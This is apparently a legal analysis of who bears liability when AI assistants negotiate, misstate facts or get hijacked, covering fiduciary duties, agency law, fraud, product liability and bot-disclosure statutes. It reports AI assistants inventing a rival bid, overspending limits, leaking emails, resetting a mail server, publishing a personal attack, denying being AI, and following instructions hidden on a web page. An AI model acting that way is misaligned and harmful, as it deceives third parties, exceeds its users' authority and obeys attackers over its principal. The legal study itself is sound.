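Steering can come from an outside tool rather than from the provider. Assistants often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other services. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open MCP endpoints. Just 9.3% of the ads these services returned carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. If such a tool had pushed Ana's assistant toward Ben, the provider might have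 earned nothing. Her complaint would then be that the provider failed to take care when it connected the assistant to an unreliable source.

### The case for fiduciary duties, and the objection

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy assistants. They argue that disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, because users may never see the options the software rejected. Their example is Amazon's shopping assistant, which can also buy from other websites. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app and favor its advertising partners, and they write that the company does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

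Under the proposal, providers would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the assistant, and could not materially harm users by steering them toward partners. They would need consent to use data from a task for any other purpose, and approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only while an assistant was acting with delegated authority. It would begin with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so it would not cover Ana's roof at first.

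Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, put forward in June 2026, would similarly prohibit self-serving conduct "to the detriment of the user". The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an introduced bill, but Genasci Smith and colleagues called it a discussion draft in August.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet fiduciary duties at all. Besides the commercial conflicts, they cite tests in which assistants disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after an urgent request from someone other than the owner. Another assistant reset an entire mail server to delete one email. They argue that software cannot reliably report its own reasoning, which the duty of disclosure requires, and that nobody has established what a competent AI agent would do. Like Kolt, they doubt that penalties would deter software.

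These are strong reasons not to make the software a fiduciary, but weaker reasons to exempt the provider. A forgetful human agent still owes a duty of care and is liable for losses caused by forgetting. A provider has money and a reputation, and it can restrict what its product does until the product is more reliable. A court also doesn't need a professional standard for AI agents to find that spending $9,400 exceeds an $8,000 limit.

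Their point about divided loyalty is harder to answer. Providers impose safety rules that override users' wishes, and an assistant loyal only to its user might help with crimes. Section 8.09 deals with part of this problem, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Some safety rules are stricter than the law, but a statute could allow those and still prohibit providers from secretly steering users for profit.

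Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, instead calls developers "shadow principals", who have a lasting but partly hidden influence over an assistant that is supposed to act for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term to include platforms and advertisers. On this view, the provider is more like a second client whose instructions Ana's broker secretly follows than like the broker. Lee thinks agency law currently lacks adequate tools for such a company, and would adapt existing fiduciary duties to cover it.

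Proving a breach would also be difficult, because Ana would need to discover the hidden instruction and show which company's decision led to the choice of Ben. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, since users rarely see the steering and each loses little. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence, and they point to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as a model for dividing duties among several firms. The Act already applies to robo-advisers, firms that manage clients' investments largely by algorithm, which suggests that a company can owe fiduciary duties for what its software does.

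A duty of loyalty would raise another problem if Ben used the same provider as Ana. Under section 8.03, an agent may not act for the other side of a deal without the principal's informed consent. The provider would be seeking the lowest price for Ana and the highest for Ben. A legislature would have to decide whether keeping their accounts and instructions separate was enough to satisfy the duty.

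## Who answers for harm and false statements

The assistant falsely told Ben that another roofer had bid $8,500. Ben may have a tort claim for fraud or carelessness, whether or not he has a contract with Ana. A principal often has to pay for an agent's tort despite having done nothing wrong, which lawyers call *vicarious liability*. But vicarious liability normally requires an agent who has committed a tort, and software cannot commit one because it is not a person.

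### When a principal pays for an agent's wrong

Suppose Ben's employee drops a bundle of shingles from Ana's roof onto a neighbor's car. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, so Ben pays for the damage even if he trained the employee carefully. He would probably not pay if the employee had left work to visit a friend across town and hit the car on the way. Courts call a minor departure from the job a *detour* and a complete one a *frolic*, and only a frolic ends the employer's liability.

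Ana does not normally pay for the car, because Ben is an independent contractor. She hired him to produce a result, and he decides how to do the work. According to Gabison and Xian's *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), courts distinguish contractors from employees by the contract and by how much control the principal exercises.

The contractor rule gives a principal less protection against an agent's lies. Under section 7.08, a principal is liable for a fraud or defamation that an agent commits through apparent authority, even if the agent is a contractor. Someone who sells a house through an estate agent can therefore be liable for what the estate agent tells the buyer. The agent's motive does not matter either. In the English case *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House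 of Lords held the firm liable, although it neither knew of the fraud nor gained from it.

Section 7.05 covers the principal's own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. If Ben hires a roofer he knows is drunk most afternoons, a neighbor harmed by the roofer's drunken work can sue Ben for hiring him.

Sections 7.07 and 7.08 do not fit Ana's assistant, because both require a tort by the agent. If a human helper had invented the rival bid, Ana could owe Ben damages even if she had told the helper to be honest. The contractor rule only removes liability, so it does not require an agent at fault, but it is fair because the injured person can usually sue the contractor instead.

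Section 7.05 fits much better, since the fault is Ana's. The previous Restatement's version also covered the use of improper "persons or instrumentalities", which could easily include software. Some courts also require that the employee commit a tort, but that requirement makes little sense for a tool, since a person who drives a truck with bad brakes is careless even though a truck can't commit a tort.

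Ana was probably not careless, since she chose a popular product and gave it a clear limit. She would be in a worse position if the agent had invented a bid when it hired her plumber and she had let it continue. A duty to watch every message would be unrealistic, given Kolt's doubts about monitoring such fast systems. It is more reasonable to expect her to set limits beforehand and respond to problems she learns about.

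### The false $8,500 bid

To prove fraud, Ben generally has to show that someone made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant him to rely on it. He must also show that he reasonably relied on it and lost money.

A lie about a competing offer can be grounds for a lawsuit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), Massachusetts's highest court allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented another tenant's offer to get a higher rent.

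Legally, the statement was probably Ana's, because her assistant made it while doing the job she gave it. Saying that she had authorized only honest bargaining would not help her. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that a principal who lets an agent make factual statements on a subject is responsible for the untrue ones too.

It is harder to show that anyone knew the statement was false. Ana did not know about the statement, and the provider's employees had never heard of Ben. The assistant's records may show that no roofer had bid $8,500, but records do not amount to a person's knowledge. Under the ordinary rules, then, the false statement to Ben was not fraud.

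This would change if Ana had told the assistant to say whatever would get the price down, because she would not have cared whether its statements were true. It would also change if she had falsely told the assistant that she had an $8,500 bid. DeMott calls an agent who unknowingly passes on a principal's lie an "innocent instrumentality", and compares this to a seller handing a buyer a catalog that the seller knows is wrong. The comparison applies equally to software, because only the principal has to be dishonest.

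Ben can still cancel the contract without proving that anyone knew the bid was false, if the false bid was material and he justifiably relied on it. Damages are harder to recover. To claim negligent misrepresentation, he would have to show that Ana was careless, and many courts limit that claim to people whose business is supplying information. The Restatement of Torts also allows damages for an innocent misrepresentation in a sale, rental or exchange, but a roofing job may be none of these.

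Ben may also have no loss that a court would measure. Suppose he first asked for $10,200 and lowered his price to $9,400 because of the supposed rival bid. Courts often compare what the victim gave up with what he received. If his work on the finished roof was worth $8,600, as in the earlier example, he received $800 more than he gave up. Some states instead put the victim where he would have been if the statement had been true, but a real rival bid would not have earned Ben a higher price. To show a loss, he would need evidence that the assistant would have paid $10,200, which its logs might contain.

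The false bid is therefore probably more useful to Ben as a reason to cancel than as a source of money. If he discovers the truth before starting work, he can cancel and take a better job if one comes along. Once the roof is finished, canceling would get him the reasonable value of $8,600 instead of the $9,400 price.

### Treating the software's information as Ana's knowledge

The rule of imputed knowledge, which treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows, might supply the missing element of the fraud. Section 5.03 extends the rule to material facts that the agent has reason to know.

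DeMott illustrates the rule with an art collector, Isabella, who sells a painting through her agent, Bernard. He tells the buyer it is a Vermeer, although he knows it is a nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine. Because the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, she is liable for fraud.

DeMott points out that imputation, though it may seem harsh, addresses a problem of incentives. Agents often learn things that their principals would prefer not to know, and both may profit if the agent keeps quiet. The buyer could rarely prove that the agent and principal had agreed to this, and imputation makes that proof unnecessary. The same incentive exists with software. Ana benefits from a lower price and may not want to learn how the assistant got it, and a provider could easily design a summary that reports the saving and leaves out the bargaining.

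In her 2026 article, however, DeMott warns that if the law treated AI systems as agents, it might charge users and developers with knowing every material fact the software holds. Mik replies that the rule concerns knowledge in human brains. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it is difficult to extract a particular fact from them. Mik also doubts that software can know anything.

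Mik's reply is convincing for facts stored in the model's weights. It is weaker for the emails, quotes and saved notes that the assistant used on this job, because a court can read them without deciding what the software knew. A court could limit imputation to those records. Even that would be harsh on Ana, who would be liable for a fraud she had never heard of because the records show no $8,500 bid. It might be fairer to use the records to decide whether she must compensate Ben, and to award punitive damages only if a human was dishonest.

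Courts would also have to decide whether it matters where the software got its information. American courts usually ignore how an agent learned a fact unless the agent had a duty to keep it confidential. One reason, in a passage DeMott quotes, is that an agent's mind "cannot be divided into compartments". English courts pay more attention to the source. In one case, a company secretary learned at a relative's funeral that someone had a claim on some of the company's shares, and the court did not treat the company as knowing it. The English approach seems better suited to software, which a provider can divide into compartments by keeping each user's data separate.

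If Ana sued the provider over the false bid, it could not use imputed knowledge to argue that she already knew what its software had done. This argument would fail even if the provider were Ana's legal agent, because imputation affects a principal's relations with third parties, not with the agent (DeMott and Tan 2025).

### Objective standards for software without intentions

Missing knowledge also causes problems outside fraud. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the fall of 2026 that hacking statutes are poorly suited to autonomous AI agents because those statutes require a person to have acted intentionally.

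*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to assign liability without proving that an AI program had a guilty mind. Courts could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a human speaker would be liable only for a knowing or reckless falsehood.

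Their main argument is that a program has no liberty to protect. American law makes it hard for a public figure to win a defamation case, for example, because fear of liability might stop people from saying true and useful things, but that fear does not silence a program. This is a good reason not to excuse the software, but a weaker reason to be strict with users, who may give up a useful tool if they have to answer for every sentence it writes.

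The two methods could produce different results for Ben. If the court presumes that the assistant intended to deceive him and holds Ana responsible for that intention, she is liable however careful she was. If the court considers only the care humans took, she probably owes nothing. Ayres and Balkin add that people should not be able to reduce their duty by replacing a human agent with an AI. That principle favors Ben, because Ana would have been liable for a human helper's lie.

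*The Phantom Agent* (2026) similarly proposes that courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the software a person.

Defamation shows the objective standard more clearly. Suppose the assistant tells Ben that Carla, the roofer who offered to do the job for $7,200, once took a customer's deposit and disappeared. The story is false, and Ben stops referring customers to her. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate before it writes. They would require designers to test the model, filter harmful output and warn users, and would expect users to check damaging claims before publishing them.

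Ana never saw the message, so she had no chance to check it. Carla would have to argue that Ana was careless to let software write to strangers about named people without review. That argument seems plausible if the system has a history of making up facts, and less plausible if it rarely does so.

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The person running the agent had given it permission to blog and reportedly did not read the post before it appeared.

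### The provider's product and the user's task

Ben and Carla would probably prefer to sue the provider, which has more money than Ana. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the victim never bought it. Gabison and Xian explain that software has features of both products and services, and that someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. One argument they give for strict liability, which requires no such proof, is that a user may be unable to spot or fix a defect in an AI system. Providers can answer that they cannot predict how millions of people will use their systems.

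Frankfurt Kurnit notes that product liability developed around physical goods. A bigger obstacle for Ben is that it generally does not cover purely financial losses. If the assistant had wrongly told him that the power line above Ana's roof was off, and he had been injured by a shock, he would have a much stronger product claim than he has over the false bid.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It would not solve Ben's problem either, because it provides compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for a bad bargain.

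Yao proposes to divide responsibility by looking at the relationship between the user's plan and the system's actions. For the step that caused the harm, a court would use the system's logs to answer four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect it to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the system take a high-risk step, such as one affecting a third party, without confirmation?

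Ana set the goal, the false bid was a means of getting a lower price, and the assistant had permission to send email. The assistant also affected a third party without asking Ana. Yao would treat this like the work of an independent contractor, so Ana would be liable mainly if she had controlled or knowingly approved the method. The provider could be liable for omitting a confirmation step. If the assistant had abandoned her goal altogether, as an employee does on a frolic, her liability would end and the provider would be strictly liable for a defective design.

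The test works well on another of Yao's examples. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had planned to seek access to Davos, but the agent came up with the sponsorship, and Yao would ask why the product had no spending cap or approval step.

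The contractor comparison is less persuasive for the false bid. Under section 7.08, a principal answers for a contractor's lies if the contractor had apparent authority, so hiring a human contractor would not have protected Ana. Yao's test would protect her better if she used software than if she hired a person, which is the result Ayres and Balkin want to avoid.

Yao's proposals on evidence seem more useful. Providers would have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter, including the user's instructions, the system's actions and any approvals. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the provider's case, or it could require the provider to prove that it was not responsible. This would help Ben, who cannot otherwise find out whether the false bid came from Ana or from the software.

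### When an outsider takes control

An outsider can also cause an assistant to do harm. Suppose a thief hides instructions on a web page about roofing, and Ana's assistant reads the page while comparing contractors. The assistant follows the instructions and sends Ana's $2,000 deposit to the thief. It also emails Ben from her account and asks him to pay the same person a refundable $500 permit fee, and he pays it.

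The thief is liable to both of them but probably cannot be found. Ana is not vicariously liable for the thief, who was never her agent. Ben could compare the assistant to the clerk in *Lloyd*, since Ana put it in a position to deceive him and why it did so should not matter. Ana could reply that the thief did not work for her, and that courts protected Crocker and the German eBay user when other people misused their accounts. Her reply seems stronger, unless she had ignored warnings about the attack.

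According to the abstract of Adrian McCullagh's article on Legal Theory Blog, AI developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hijacking only if they contributed to the risk, particularly through poor security or a failure of control. A criminal's intervention can break the chain of causation, but it usually does not when the defendant should have guarded against that very crime. Providers know that attackers hide instructions in web pages, but Ana and Ben would still have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this attack.

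They probably could not rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. The rule generally requires that the defendant had exclusive control, and here the provider, Ana and the thief each had some control. McCullagh concludes that victims of hacked AI systems may have no remedy, and suggests that legislatures consider strict liability or compulsory insurance. Strict liability for providers would suit this case, because neither Ana nor Ben can inspect the assistant's defenses.

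### California's new law and the FTC's position

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which the defense that an AI acted autonomously had succeeded, though it mentioned Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. Business groups worried that the bill would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

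AB 316 would prevent Ana from arguing that she is not responsible because the assistant invented the bid by itself, but she could still argue that Ben has failed to prove fraud because nobody knew the bid was false. The committee noted that plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that an AI agent can take the blame. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 and said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" these tools. He compared them to a hammer, whose user should face the consequences, and said audit trails had shown AI companies' supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what people had told them to do. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson wants to apply existing consumer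 protection and product liability law before considering new legislation.

The hammer comparison fits a company that tells its software to break into a website. It fits Ana less well, since she asked for a roofer, not a false bid. Ferguson's earlier position on providers was narrower than his recent remarks might suggest. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recalls Ferguson's 2024 dissent in a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In it, Ferguson argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. Brinsa also points out that Ferguson's Austin remarks are not law.

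The FTC can act against a deceptive business practice without proving intent, so it doesn't have to establish who knew a statement was false. But Ben cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency is unlikely to pursue a homeowner. The FTC's approach matters more to businesses such as Laura Mack's landlord. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports FTC Chair Ferguson's view that businesses remain responsible when an AI agent they use causes a problem.

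Under current American law, the losses would probably fall as follows:

| What happens | User | Provider | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a rival bid and nobody knows | Ana may lose the contract, but probably owes no damages unless she was careless | Probably owes nothing for a purely financial loss | Ben can cancel, but bears any loss he cannot prove or recover |
| Ana tells the assistant to invent the bid | Ana owes damages for fraud | Usually owes nothing unless it knew or encouraged the practice | Ben recovers what he can prove he lost |
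| The assistant defames Carla | Ana pays if she was careless in letting it write without review | Pays if careless design caused the statement | Carla bears the loss if nobody was careless |
| A false safety message injures Ben | Ana pays if she was careless | Pays if the product was defective or the company was careless | Ben bears the loss if he can prove neither |
| A thief hijacks the assistant | Ana bears the loss of her deposit unless the provider or her bank must cover it | Pays if poor security allowed the theft | Ben bears the loss of his $500 unless he can prove that Ana or the provider was careless |

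## What bot-disclosure statutes require, and whether they reach a user's assistant

Agency law does not require anyone to tell Ben that software is writing in Ana's name. Legislatures can impose that duty, and several have passed bot-disclosure statutes. Most of these laws address a company's chatbot talking to a customer. But in the example of Ana's roof, the customer uses the software and the business reads what it writes.

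Whether a statute covers Ana's case depends on who owes the duty, whom it protects, where it applies and whether it requires an intent to deceive. To compare the statutes, suppose the negotiation takes place in each jurisdiction in turn, and Ana never told her assistant how to present itself.

### California's bot law

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), took effect in July 2019. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The prohibition applies only if the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

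The statute protects businesses as well as consumers and covers purchases as well as sales, so Ana could violate it. On the original facts she has not, because she never meant Ben to think that a human was writing and did not know about the false rival bid. She probably would have violated it if she had told the assistant to pass for a human and invent the bid. If she had told it only to pass for a human, and everything else it wrote was true, it would be hard to show that she meant to deceive Ben about the content of its messages.

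The assistant's account may also fall outside the definition of a bot. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, an automated online account is a bot only if practically everything it does or posts is "not the result of a person". That definition fits a fake social media profile well, but it may not cover the email account in version A, which Ana and the assistant both use. Version D fits better because only the assistant uses Sam Reed's address. Ana could still argue that the messages are "the result of a person" because she assigned the task.

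"Online" also has a narrow meaning, referring only to what appears on a public-facing website or application. A chat window on Ben's website fits that meaning better than a private email does, and an ordinary phone call does not fit it.

The statute has no penalty of its own. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), individuals cannot sue under it, but the state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law concerns business practices, and a homeowner hiring a roofer is not really running a business, so it is doubtful that anyone could fine Ana under it, even if she had deliberately broken the bot law. Ben would have to rely on ordinary fraud law.

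The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) (AB 410) would have fixed most of these gaps. It would have removed the intent requirement and made anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another" ensure that the bot:

- reveals that it is a bot when it first communicates with someone
- answers truthfully if anyone asks
- does not try to mislead anyone about being a bot

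The new definition covered applications as well as accounts, so it would probably not have mattered that Ana shared her email account with the assistant. In versions A and D she could have faced a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

Journalists had already shown why a duty to answer truthfully might be necessary. *AB 410* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill, quotes WIRED's tests of Meta chatbots modeled on celebrities. When WIRED asked one based on chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, it replied, "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love," although a label under its name identified it as AI.

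The bill's author also agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). If Ana had read and approved each message, she would probably have owed Ben no disclosure. But the analysis does not explain how much oversight is enough, so the exemption might not cover a person who taps "approve" on a summary without reading the email.

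AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, with Microsoft among its supporters. A Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, and it did not become law. The official summary of another California chatbot law, signed thirteen months later, still describes the 2018 rule as existing law.

### New Jersey's broader rule

New Jersey's law, in force since July 2020, is the American bot statute most likely to apply to Ana. *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (New Jersey Legislature, 2019) prohibits a person from using an online bot to communicate with someone in the state in connection with "the sale or advertisement of any merchandise or real estate" unless the person clearly discloses the bot at the outset. A similar rule covers election campaigning. The act does not require an intent to deceive, and neither side has to be a business or a consumer.

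Ana might object that she was buying a service, not selling merchandise, but this objection is fairly weak. Her assistant communicated with Ben in connection with a sale, even though he was the seller. The act does not define "merchandise", but the state's Consumer Fraud Act uses nearly the same phrase and defines the word to include services. The New Jersey Supreme Court called that definition "expansive" when applying it to a customized tow truck. A court could still conclude that the legislature was concerned only with sellers.

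New Jersey defines a bot much as California does, but its definition depends on whether a "live natural person" directly generated the account's actions. This wording defeats the argument that the messages are Ana's because she assigned the task. Version D is probably a violation, at least if the assistant contacted Ben through a website or application, but version A may not be, because Ana also writes from the same account. The state could respond that the relevant account is the one she has with the provider, where software does nearly everything.

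It would be odd for the outcome to depend on this, because Ben is equally unaware of the AI in both versions, and an email from Ana's long-established personal address may be more convincing than one from a stranger.

The penalty is $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that. Suppose the assistant wrote to ten roofers as Sam Reed, and a court counted each roofer as a separate offense. Ana would owe $87,500, more than ten times the $8,000 price of the roof. The state would collect the money, and the act would not cancel Ben's contract or compensate him.

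### Utah, Maine and Colorado

A Utah law might have covered Ana before the state narrowed it. The Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applied to any person who "uses, prompts, or otherwise causes" generative AI to interact with someone in connection with the laws that the state's consumer protection division enforces. That person had to disclose the AI if asked. If Ben had written, "Is this really Ana?", she might have been responsible for a truthful answer. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the duty also covered dealings between businesses.

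The legislature replaced this rule in May 2025. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a "supplier" that uses generative AI to interact with an individual in connection with a consumer transaction must disclose this if the individual makes a clear and unambiguous request to know whether a human or an AI is responding. The Utah Code's *Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act* (2025) defines a supplier as a seller, broker or other person who "regularly solicits, engages in, or enforces consumer transactions".

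Read literally, the end of that definition could include anyone who shops often, but the examples before it mostly describe the selling side. Ana's roofing job is a consumer transaction, and Ben is its supplier. If his software wrote to her and she asked whether it was human, he would have to tell her the truth. The statute would not require Ana to answer if Ben asked the same about her software.

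Utah also requires some licensed professionals to disclose, without being asked, that they are using generative AI when the conversation involves sensitive data or advice on subjects such as health, money or law. A violation can cost up to $2,500. A court may also order the violator to pay money it received to the person harmed, which is more than California or New Jersey offers.

Maine's rule is easier to trigger than Utah's, but it protects only consumers. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids a person to use a chatbot or other computer technology in trade and commerce with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the person gives clear notice that it is not. The rule applies even if the consumer doesn't ask, and a violation can be established without proof of intent. Breaking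 the rule violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act.

Maine's rule does not help Ben, because he is not a consumer when he sells a roof. It would fit the case of Laura Mack, the tenant whose landlord's AI agreed to a later rent date, if a court treated the rent negotiation as trade and commerce. Her case arose in North Carolina, but a Maine tenant who received similar unlabeled emails could argue that a reasonable person would have thought someone in the office was writing them.

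Colorado's 2024 AI Act protected consumers who interacted with AI systems, but Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* (2026) explains that a new act replaces it. The new act instead covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

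Colorado's new duty concerns how a business reached a decision rather than whether a person or a bot is writing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a consumer who receives an adverse decision must get a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days and can ask for human review. This does not cover a roofer whose bid a homeowner's assistant rejects, because the roofer is not a consumer receiving a decision from a business.

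### Customer service and companion chatbots

California's newest disclosure law, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

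The main remedy in California's AB 1609 is access to a human, and disclosure is a small part of the law. In *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee writes of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them". From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request or arrange a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

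Suppose Ana's assistant asks a large electronics store to refund $300 because a television she bought has gone on sale. The store's chatbot must disclose that it is a bot if it might pass for human. If the assistant then asks for a human on Ana's behalf, the store may have to find an employee within 15 minutes. AB 1609 does not require Ana or her provider to tell that employee that they are talking to software.

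OpenAI and Meta are large enough to fall under AB 1609 when their chatbots serve their customers. But when a Dot writes to Ben, it is not serving him as a customer of OpenAI.

Separate laws cover companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five states define the product broadly enough to include almost any software that simulates conversation, but every law except Hawaii's has exceptions for business or other narrow uses. These laws fit Ana's assistant poorly because they require disclosure to the user, and Ana already knows she is using an AI. Ben would have to argue that replying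 to an email made him a user.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the product instead of the person who uses it. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that the people concerned learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(5) requires clear information by the time of the first interaction at the latest, so an assistant's disclosure would be too late if it first appeared in a follow-up email.

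The duty in article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, did not postpone it, though it did postpone rules for high-risk systems and give providers of existing products more time to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

The provider is normally the company that develops the assistant, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. An American company is covered if it puts the product on the EU market. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but article 50 still applies. The Act defines a *deployer* as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its authority, but excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Ana has no duty of her own.

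Ben would probably count as one of the people concerned, because Article 50(1) refers to "natural persons", not to consumers, customers or users. The Act's introductory recitals mention the risk that such systems may impersonate or deceive people, and that risk is greater for Ben, who did not choose the assistant, than for Ana, who did.

A provider could reply that the assistant interacts directly only with Ana, and that sending email is a side effect, as it is with a word processor. That reply might work for a product that drafts messages and sends only those Ana approves, because Ben would then be dealing with Ana. It is much less convincing for a product advertised as able to negotiate or make calls. That software reads Ben's question and decides how to answer, possibly without Ana knowing about the exchange.

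Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying article 50, and the Commission began consulting on them in September 2025. Guidelines can help providers distinguish drafting from direct interaction, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The exception for obvious cases depends on what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realize in the circumstances. In version A, an email from Ana's address with her name at the bottom does not make it obvious that Ben is dealing with an AI. He may become suspicious if every reply arrives within two seconds, even at 3 a.m., but he should not have to work it out from reply times. The exception could grow if people come to assume that assistants write most routine email, because a provider might then argue that no reasonable person still needs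 to be told.

A duty on the provider has an advantage over the American rules on users because Ana does not need to read a statute before hiring a roofer. The provider can add a one-sentence disclosure to every first message. The provider also cannot easily escape the duty by leaving the decision to her. A product with a switch labeled "don't mention that you're an AI" is probably not designed as article 50(1) requires. The provider has a much better defense if Ana defeats a well-designed safeguard with a clever prompt.

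Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Ben can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. Article 50 does not give him a right to cancel the contract, and it would not require the assistant to reveal Ana's name or her $8,000 limit. Version C, in which the assistant says that it is an AI but not whom it acts for, would comply.

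### Artificial voices on the telephone

If the assistant telephones Ben instead of writing to him, different American rules apply, based on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to the Senate analysis of AB 410, the ruling followed calls to New Hampshire voters in which a voice resembling President Joe Biden's encouraged them not to vote.

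The TCPA mainly requires consent, unlike a bot-disclosure statute. With some exceptions, a caller needs the recipient's consent before using an artificial voice to call a cell phone or a home line. The rule doesn't cover ordinary business landlines. Many small roofers advertise a cell phone number, though, and it is debatable whether Ben consents to AI calls about roofing by putting his number on a van. He can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the violation was willful.

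The FCC's rules also require an artificial-voice message to identify, at the beginning, the business, individual or other entity responsible for initiating the call. The caller must provide a telephone number during or after the message. This rule does not require the caller to disclose that the voice is artificial.

It is less certain whose name the call must include. In a 2015 order, the FCC treated users of the messaging app TextMe as the senders of its invitations because they chose the recipients and decided whether to send them. Ana decided that she wanted a roofer, but her assistant picked Ben and decided when to call. A court might therefore regard the provider as the caller. If so, the assistant might satisfy the rule by saying "I'm calling from OpenAI," without telling Ben who wants the roof.

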